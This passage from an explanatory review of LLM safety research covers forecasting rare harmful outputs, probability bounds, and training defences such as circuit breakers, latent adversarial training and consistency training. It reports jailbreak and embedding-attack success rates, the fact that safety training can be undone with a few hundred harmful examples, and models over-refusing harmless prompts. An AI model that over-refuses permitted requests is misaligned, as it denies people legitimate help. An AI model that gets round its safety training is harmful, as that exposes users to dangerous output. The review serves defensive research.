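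Angell and colleagues also found that they could use 30% of 7,725 paraphrased prompts to predict the worst case among the other 70%, based on estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. This was an easier test, because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the sample, and a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion requires six. In the invented example, the same line would put the worst of a billion prompts at 87%, but nobody in these studies measured a billion prompts to check whether the line stays straight that far.

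### When the sample misses the worst prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word when given real chatbot prompts marked as toxic. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one sample, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

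They separate three sources of error. One is chance variation in the highest scores. When a line is fitted to the top ten scores, this variation tends to make the forecast too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of forecasts were too low. Another is curvature, since the forecast can be too high or too low if the real curve bends away from the line.

The third is the most worrying. A dangerous kind of prompt may be too rare to show up in the sample but still occur in deployment. Suppose 1 prompt in 100,000 comes from a group that knows an unusually effective wording. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of these prompts, while a million prompts would contain about ten. Even if the line fit all the other prompts perfectly, it would not predict the harm from these. More careful fitting can't fix this, because the sample doesn't contain the necessary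 information.

A small change in who is asking can have the same effect. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases if the number of prompts is large enough. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, they sampled only the mildest type of prompt and tested the forecast on the other types. The squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

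### A guaranteed minimum for one prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a minimum value of p for a single prompt, rather than forecasting over many prompts. Ordinary sampling is a poor way to find this minimum. If n sampled answers are all harmless, the usual 95% confidence interval for p runs from zero to about 3.7/n. A thousand harmless answers would therefore show only that p is probably below 0.37%, and the minimum would still be zero.

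The method treats all possible answers as a tree that starts at the prompt, with each branch adding one token. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the probabilities of the tokens leading to it, which the model gives exactly. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful answers would give p, but the tree is far too large to search completely.

Activations help to choose which branches to search. Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. The difference between their average activations gives a harmful direction v. Each partial answer y then gets a priority,

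priority(y) = (b / length of y + the sum over layers ℓ of cos(v, h_ℓ(y))) · P(y)

where h_ℓ(y) is the activation at layer ℓ, P(y) is the probability of the partial answer, and b is a constant that keeps the search from abandoning short answers too early. The search repeatedly extends the partial answer with the highest priority. When it reaches a harmful one, it adds P(y) to a running total and stops following that branch.

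Suppose the search finds two harmful branches, with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.00003. No answer can follow both, so their probabilities add, and p must be at least 0.00023. This bound holds even if the direction v has nothing to do with harm, because v affects which branches the search visits but not their probabilities. A poor direction only makes the bound weaker. Unlike certificates based on smoothness, this bound does not need a Lipschitz constant.

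The minimum can prove that a model is unsafe if it is high enough, but a low minimum doesn't show that a model is safe, because p could be much higher. For one harmful request to Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 1, the search showed that p was at least about 4 × 10^−7, while sampling with the same computing budget showed that it was probably below 5%. For a request to Phi-4, the corresponding range was 2 × 10^−14 to 26%.

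The guarantee also depends on how one defines harm. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, even though one of the requests described an authorised, peaceful purpose. The bound there applies to the appearance of those terms, not to actual danger. The proof assumes that once a partial answer is harmful, nothing added later can make it harmless. This is always true when harm is defined by a list of forbidden terms. But a human or model grader might change their verdict after reading the rest, and the running total could then be too high.

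### Estimating what is too rare to sample

Angell and colleagues estimate p itself, using a method called importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by changing its activations along a refusal direction, then sample from that version and correct for the difference. Each harmful answer counts as

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version)

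For example, suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and that version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce each one. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.001, so the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers. In the paper's tests, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

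The estimate is correct on average, but if the unsafe version seldom gives the kind of harmful answer that the original would, the estimate from a single run can be badly wrong and will usually be too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

Earlier work tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs without having to find any examples of them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied tiny transformers with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often random text would make a model choose a particular next token, for tokens with true probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5.

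One of the paper's methods splits each activation into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder. It treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every remainder, so n real activations give n² artificial ones. About 65,000 runs of the model therefore produce over four billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would lead to the rare token. Importance sampling was more accurate in the paper's experiments, but it has to find inputs that trigger the rare output. The activation method could still work when such inputs are practically impossible to find.

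Its weakness is that it assumes the two parts are independent. They are uncorrelated by construction, but they could still become extreme together, or one could limit the other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this assumption with a gradual search through activation space. The search moves through increasingly rare levels and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each level from the previous one. If each of these probabilities is one in ten, seven levels give an estimate of 10^−7.

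The new method was more accurate than the older one on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about equal on the two-layer model, when the scoring penalised high and low estimates about equally. The older method could do better when the scoring penalised low estimates much more heavily, because it tends to estimate too high. The new method depends on a fitted description of which activations are normal, so its estimate will be wrong if that description is wrong. Both studies predict single tokens in very small models, which is much simpler than predicting a harmful answer from a chatbot.

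### Whose prompts?

Any estimate over many prompts depends on the source of the prompts as well as the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. It generates prompts by a fixed mathematical procedure, which makes comparisons between models fair, but the paper acknowledges that its estimates don't measure how often real users would see the behaviour.

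*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI gets closer to real use by replaying past conversations. OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next response. In a study of GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for types of undesired behaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But Eshra and colleagues note that the method becomes imprecise for very rare events. The conversations also come from users of the earlier model, and some users will behave differently once they learn what the new one can do.

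Jailbreaks can reverse which of two models is more likely to give a harmful answer. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of harmful answers by following the likeliest branches of the answer tree. Four open models all refused 100 harmful requests when they always chose the likeliest token. Even so, the measured probability of a harmful answer was 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B and about 50 times higher, 0.211, for Mistral-7B. The highest probability across 18 known jailbreaks was 0.907 for Qwen and 0.782 for Mistral.

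The forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that people don't adapt, so each prompt is an independent draw from the same source. A real attacker who finds a prompt that sometimes works can keep sending it and share it with others.

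## Can training make behaviour change less abruptly?

Training can make a model's behaviour depend less on how someone words a request, but it often also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Some methods move the point at which behaviour changes without making the change more gradual, and one is designed to make the change more abrupt.

### Penalising harm by degrees

OpenAI's August 2025 paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives an example of how brittle conventional refusal training can be. OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. It answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

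Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward is

r = h · s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. An answer that follows OpenAI's policy has s = 1, a severe violation has s = 0, and a minor or borderline violation falls in between. The model can earn helpfulness by doing the task, or by explaining why it can't and suggesting a safe alternative.

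Suppose a model can give either a detailed answer with h = 0.9 or a general one with h = 0.6 and s = 1. The detailed answer earns 0.9 · s and the general one earns 0.6, so the detailed answer is better only if s is above 2/3. The best answer still switches abruptly at s = 2/3, but both answers earn the same reward there, so a model that picks the wrong one near that point loses very little reward. With a yes-or-no reward, it could lose the full reward for the same mistake.

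The method therefore makes the reward change more smoothly with the severity of an answer, but this doesn't guarantee that rewording a request will have little effect. Under OpenAI's policy, the model's response should still change sharply if users state that they want to cause harm. The model should then refuse them even general information that it would give to others.

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. These models differ in many ways, so OpenAI also compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Safe-completion training made that model safer on dual-use prompts but left its safety about the same on malicious ones, so some of GPT-5's improvement probably came from other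 changes.

The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, a model grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two models on prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's safe, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%.

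In the controlled comparison, the safe answers to harmless prompts became slightly more helpful, so safe-completion training did not seem to cause more mistaken refusals. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A one-point gain can reflect a small change, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety information scores 2.

The prompts came from real users, but OpenAI did not test whether paraphrases of the same request got equally safe answers. Uppaal and colleagues found that many answers to dual-use requests were unsafe even when they were high-level. They point out that a model can fail to detect that a request calls for limits, or detect this and then exceed them as it writes.

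### Training against altered activations

Other methods work on the model's activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, searched for small pushes that would make a model answer harmful requests, then trained it to refuse despite them. Let f be the part of the model that turns a request x into activations, and g the part that turns activations into an answer. The search looks for the push δ that minimises

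loss(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where the loss is small if the model is likely to give that answer, and ε limits the size of the push. Training then changes the model's weights to minimise

loss(g(f(x) + δ), refusal)

with the push still in place. The researchers applied pushes at four layers and also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other abilities.

They then tested Llama-3-8B against five kinds of text attack, which succeeded 21.8% of the time on average before any extra training. Refusal training alone reduced this to 7.2%, and adding pushes to the activations and input embeddings during training reduced it to 2.2%. The attacks were unlike these pushes, so the benefit carried over to new conditions. However, the researchers could still find successful jailbreaks by hand.

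The measured side effects were small. The model answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, down from 100%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

Latent adversarial training makes behaviour less sensitive to activation changes around the harmful requests used in training, but it can do this without making the model any smoother. As with the certificates described earlier, the model keeps refusing after any activation change smaller than m/L, where m is the refusal score's margin above the threshold. Training can increase this distance by raising m, which moves the boundary further from the harmful request, but the score still changes just as steeply there. If a harmless request lies within the new distance of the harmful request, the model will refuse it too.

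### Making harmful states break down

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to stop a model from finishing a harmful answer, whatever prompt had led to it. Let h_old be an activation in the original model and h_new the corresponding activation in the model being trained. For harmful texts, training minimises

max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

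which reaches zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one. For texts that the model should handle as before, it minimises

‖h_old − h_new‖

which keeps the activations where they were. When the trained model begins a harmful answer, its activations should move into an unfamiliar state and the answer should break down.

This training makes the model less smooth by design. Suppose a harmful and a harmless text have activations of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.98, so that they are 0.2 apart. If training rotates the harmful one by 90 degrees without changing its length, it moves by √2, or about 1.41. If the harmless one stays where it is, the two end up at least 1.21 apart, at least six times the original distance.

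In the original tests, harmful compliance fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. These figures are averages over plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of them used in training. General abilities barely changed. But Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the data for preserving behaviour, so it was no longer a fair test of mistaken refusals.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later retested both models with stronger attacks on the input embeddings. These attacks succeeded 100% of the time on each model, compared with 15.7% and 9.6% in the original tests. Such attacks require the model's weights and also succeed every time on some ordinary chat models, so the results show that the protection is limited but not that it is useless.

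*HARC* (July 2026) tested circuit breakers against four text-only attacks, on two models that its researchers retrained. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harm score fell from 0.43 to 0.12 for Llama-3.1-8B but only from 0.63 to 0.51 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts hardly changed for Llama and fell for Qwen.

### Linking harm to refusal

HARC itself tries to make a model refuse whenever it recognises harm. It measures p_harm, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the last instruction token, and p_ref, the corresponding value for the refusal direction at the last template token. For harmful requests, training minimises

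max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

and for harmless ones it minimises

max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

Both readings should therefore be at least 0.5 for a harmful request and no higher than zero for a harmless one. For example, if a jailbreak leaves p_harm at 0.6 but lowers p_ref to 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all of it from the weakened refusal signal.

HARC applies a similar loss to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because some models detect harm only after they start answering. Other terms train the model to refuse and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones. The two directions become more alike because training raises both readings on the same requests, although no term directly makes one reading depend on the other.

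The table shows each measure before and after training. The harm score is an average over the same four attacks, and CoCoNot is another test of mistaken refusals.

| Model | Harm score | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.13 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 → 0.06 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
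| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.52 → 0.15 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

The smaller models mostly became less likely to refuse harmless requests, but both larger models became more likely to. *HARC* describes the larger models' refusals as close to their original level, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's refusals on CoCoNot rising more than fivefold.

Further tests on Llama-3.1-8B show which parts of the method matter. Training only on examples of refusals raised XSTest refusals to 23.9%. Keeping the answers to harmless requests close to the original ones lowered this to 6.5%, but the harm score on three of the attacks was still 0.23. Adding the two direction losses lowered the harm score to 0.12, and using only the loss on the prompt lowered it equally well.

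HARC smooths the path from activations to behaviour only in that it should make refusal follow the harm reading more closely, so it depends on that reading being right. One of the four attacks is barely detectable along either direction in the prompt, and HARC lowered that attack's harm score only from 0.35 to 0.29 on Llama-3.1-8B. Karne found that indirect wording also lowers the harm reading, so HARC may also be less effective against harmful requests that don't state their aim.

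The test prompts did not overlap with the training data, but the attacks were not designed to defeat HARC. Anyone with the model's weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples, while undoing circuit breakers took about 400. Varying the refusal phrasings, as Labunets did, might make refusal harder to remove, but *HARC* did not try this.

### Training models to ignore the wording

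The most direct way to reduce the effect of wording is to penalise it. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, describe a general objective,

loss = the average of d(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are two versions of the same prompt, f is the model's output or some of its activations, and d measures how much they differ. The loss is zero if f always gives the same result, so a model could minimise it by ignoring the prompt altogether. The training needs something else to keep the behaviour correct.

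Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, applied this idea to guard models that judge answers. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave another polite refusal only 0.41. Their method generates paraphrases of an answer, sets a target score t for the whole set, and trains the guard to minimise

(|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

where the p's are its scores for the n paraphrases.

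The choice of target score matters. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.95 and 0.95, and anything above 0.5 counts as safe. Their average is 0.6, so training towards it would make the guard call all five safe, although it originally called three of them unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos found that training towards the average often gave the fewest changes of verdict, but made guards less accurate and too ready to call answers safe. Their method checks whether a few scores are unusually high or low and moves the target towards the main group. In this example, the target would be 0.4.

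After training, the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 fell from 44.5% to 24.7%. Its accuracy on a separate set of answers labelled by people rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. The 44.5% is an average that gives equal weight to answers the guard had rated clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe. Only 0.25% of the clearly safe answers had a paraphrase that changed the verdict, so ordinary harmless text may have been less affected than the average across the three groups.

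Results were mixed on styles that the guards had not seen in training, such as legal language and pirate talk. For clearly safe answers, the share whose verdict changed rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 and fell from 9.7% to 4.0% for the larger ShieldGemma, a Google guard. If those answers really were safe, some of Llama Guard's extra changes are false alarms. Karne's retraining on levels of explicitness is related but uses harmful and harmless labels, while this method uses the guard's own scores. If a guard is wrong about most paraphrases of an answer, the training can make it wrong about all of them.

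Chat models can learn consistency in a similar way. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used harmful requests that Google's models refused when they were asked plainly but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. One method trained a model to give the jailbreak version the same response it had given the plain version. Another trained it to have the same activations for the tokens at the end of both versions.

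Training the model to match answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The tests included some jailbreaks that were not in the training data. However, the model then answered only 75.5% of harmless prompts designed to look harmful, compared with 88.3% after training to match activations. Jailbreaks succeeded more often after training to match activations, at 38.1% across two tests, compared with 5.7% after training to match answers.

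Training a model to answer more consistently does not necessarily make its activations more similar, or vice versa. Irpan and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to ignore users' mistaken opinions. Training it to give the same answer with and without the opinion moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while training it to match the activations barely improved the measure of whether the answers matched. Such changes in activations could affect a probe trained on the original model.

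Gautam and colleagues also found that the choice of training target can reverse the effect. They tried to stop Gemma-3-27B from sounding distressed after a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Training the model to match its normal answers nearly eliminated the problem, but three methods that matched internal states made the problem worse.

Consistency is also harmful if the behaviour being copied is bad. Irpan and colleagues removed training examples where the model's original answer was unsafe, because training on them could have made the model consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) notes that researchers have since shown consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

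### When similar requests deserve different answers

A smooth response is wrong wherever the right answer changes abruptly. Let f be the probability that a model refuses, and suppose it should refuse request x and answer request y, which are a distance d apart. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then

(1 − f(x)) + f(y) ≥ 1 − L · d

The left side adds the chance of wrongly answering x to the chance of wrongly refusing y. In Frias's embeddings, "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" are 0.28 apart. If L is 1 and only one of these instructions is safe in a particular trial, a model that refuses the dangerous one 90% of the time must also refuse the safe one at least 62% of the time.

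Training on paraphrases can create this problem when the paraphrases don't mean the same thing. Pinneri and Louizos paired a sentence saying that people are legally required to return to their home countries with one saying that they "should go back to their own country", which could easily be an insult. Llama Guard originally scored them 0.50 and 0.02 for safety, and after training it scored them 0.19 and 0.06. It became more consistent mainly by scoring the neutral sentence as less safe.

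In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer ordinary questions about politics. Their ideal refusal rule has a sharp boundary, with a refusal probability of 1 for manipulative requests and 0 for everything else. A trained model's refusal probability changes more smoothly, and the model can also refuse harmless requests nearby.

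In one experiment, training on refusals alone raised a model's refusal rate on manipulative requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. Its rate of unsafe answers on three general tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, even though the training covered only politics. But the model also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. Much of the apparent improvement in general safety may have been a tendency to refuse anything that sounded dangerous.

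*HARC* reports an even clearer case in its comparison of methods. After training with a method called RepBend, Qwen-2.5-7B had an average harm score of only 0.02, but it also refused every harmless XSTest prompt. A model that refuses everything never changes its behaviour abruptly, but it is also useless.

López-Ávila and colleagues sharpened the boundary by adding harmless counterparts of the harmful requests, with the same topic but a different purpose. On 1,539 new pairs, this cut refusals of the harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the harmful ones fell less, from 91.9% to 87.7%, so the gap widened from 59 to 84 percentage points. The new pairs came from a separate batch of prompts but were still about politics, so the study does not show that the approach works in other subjects.
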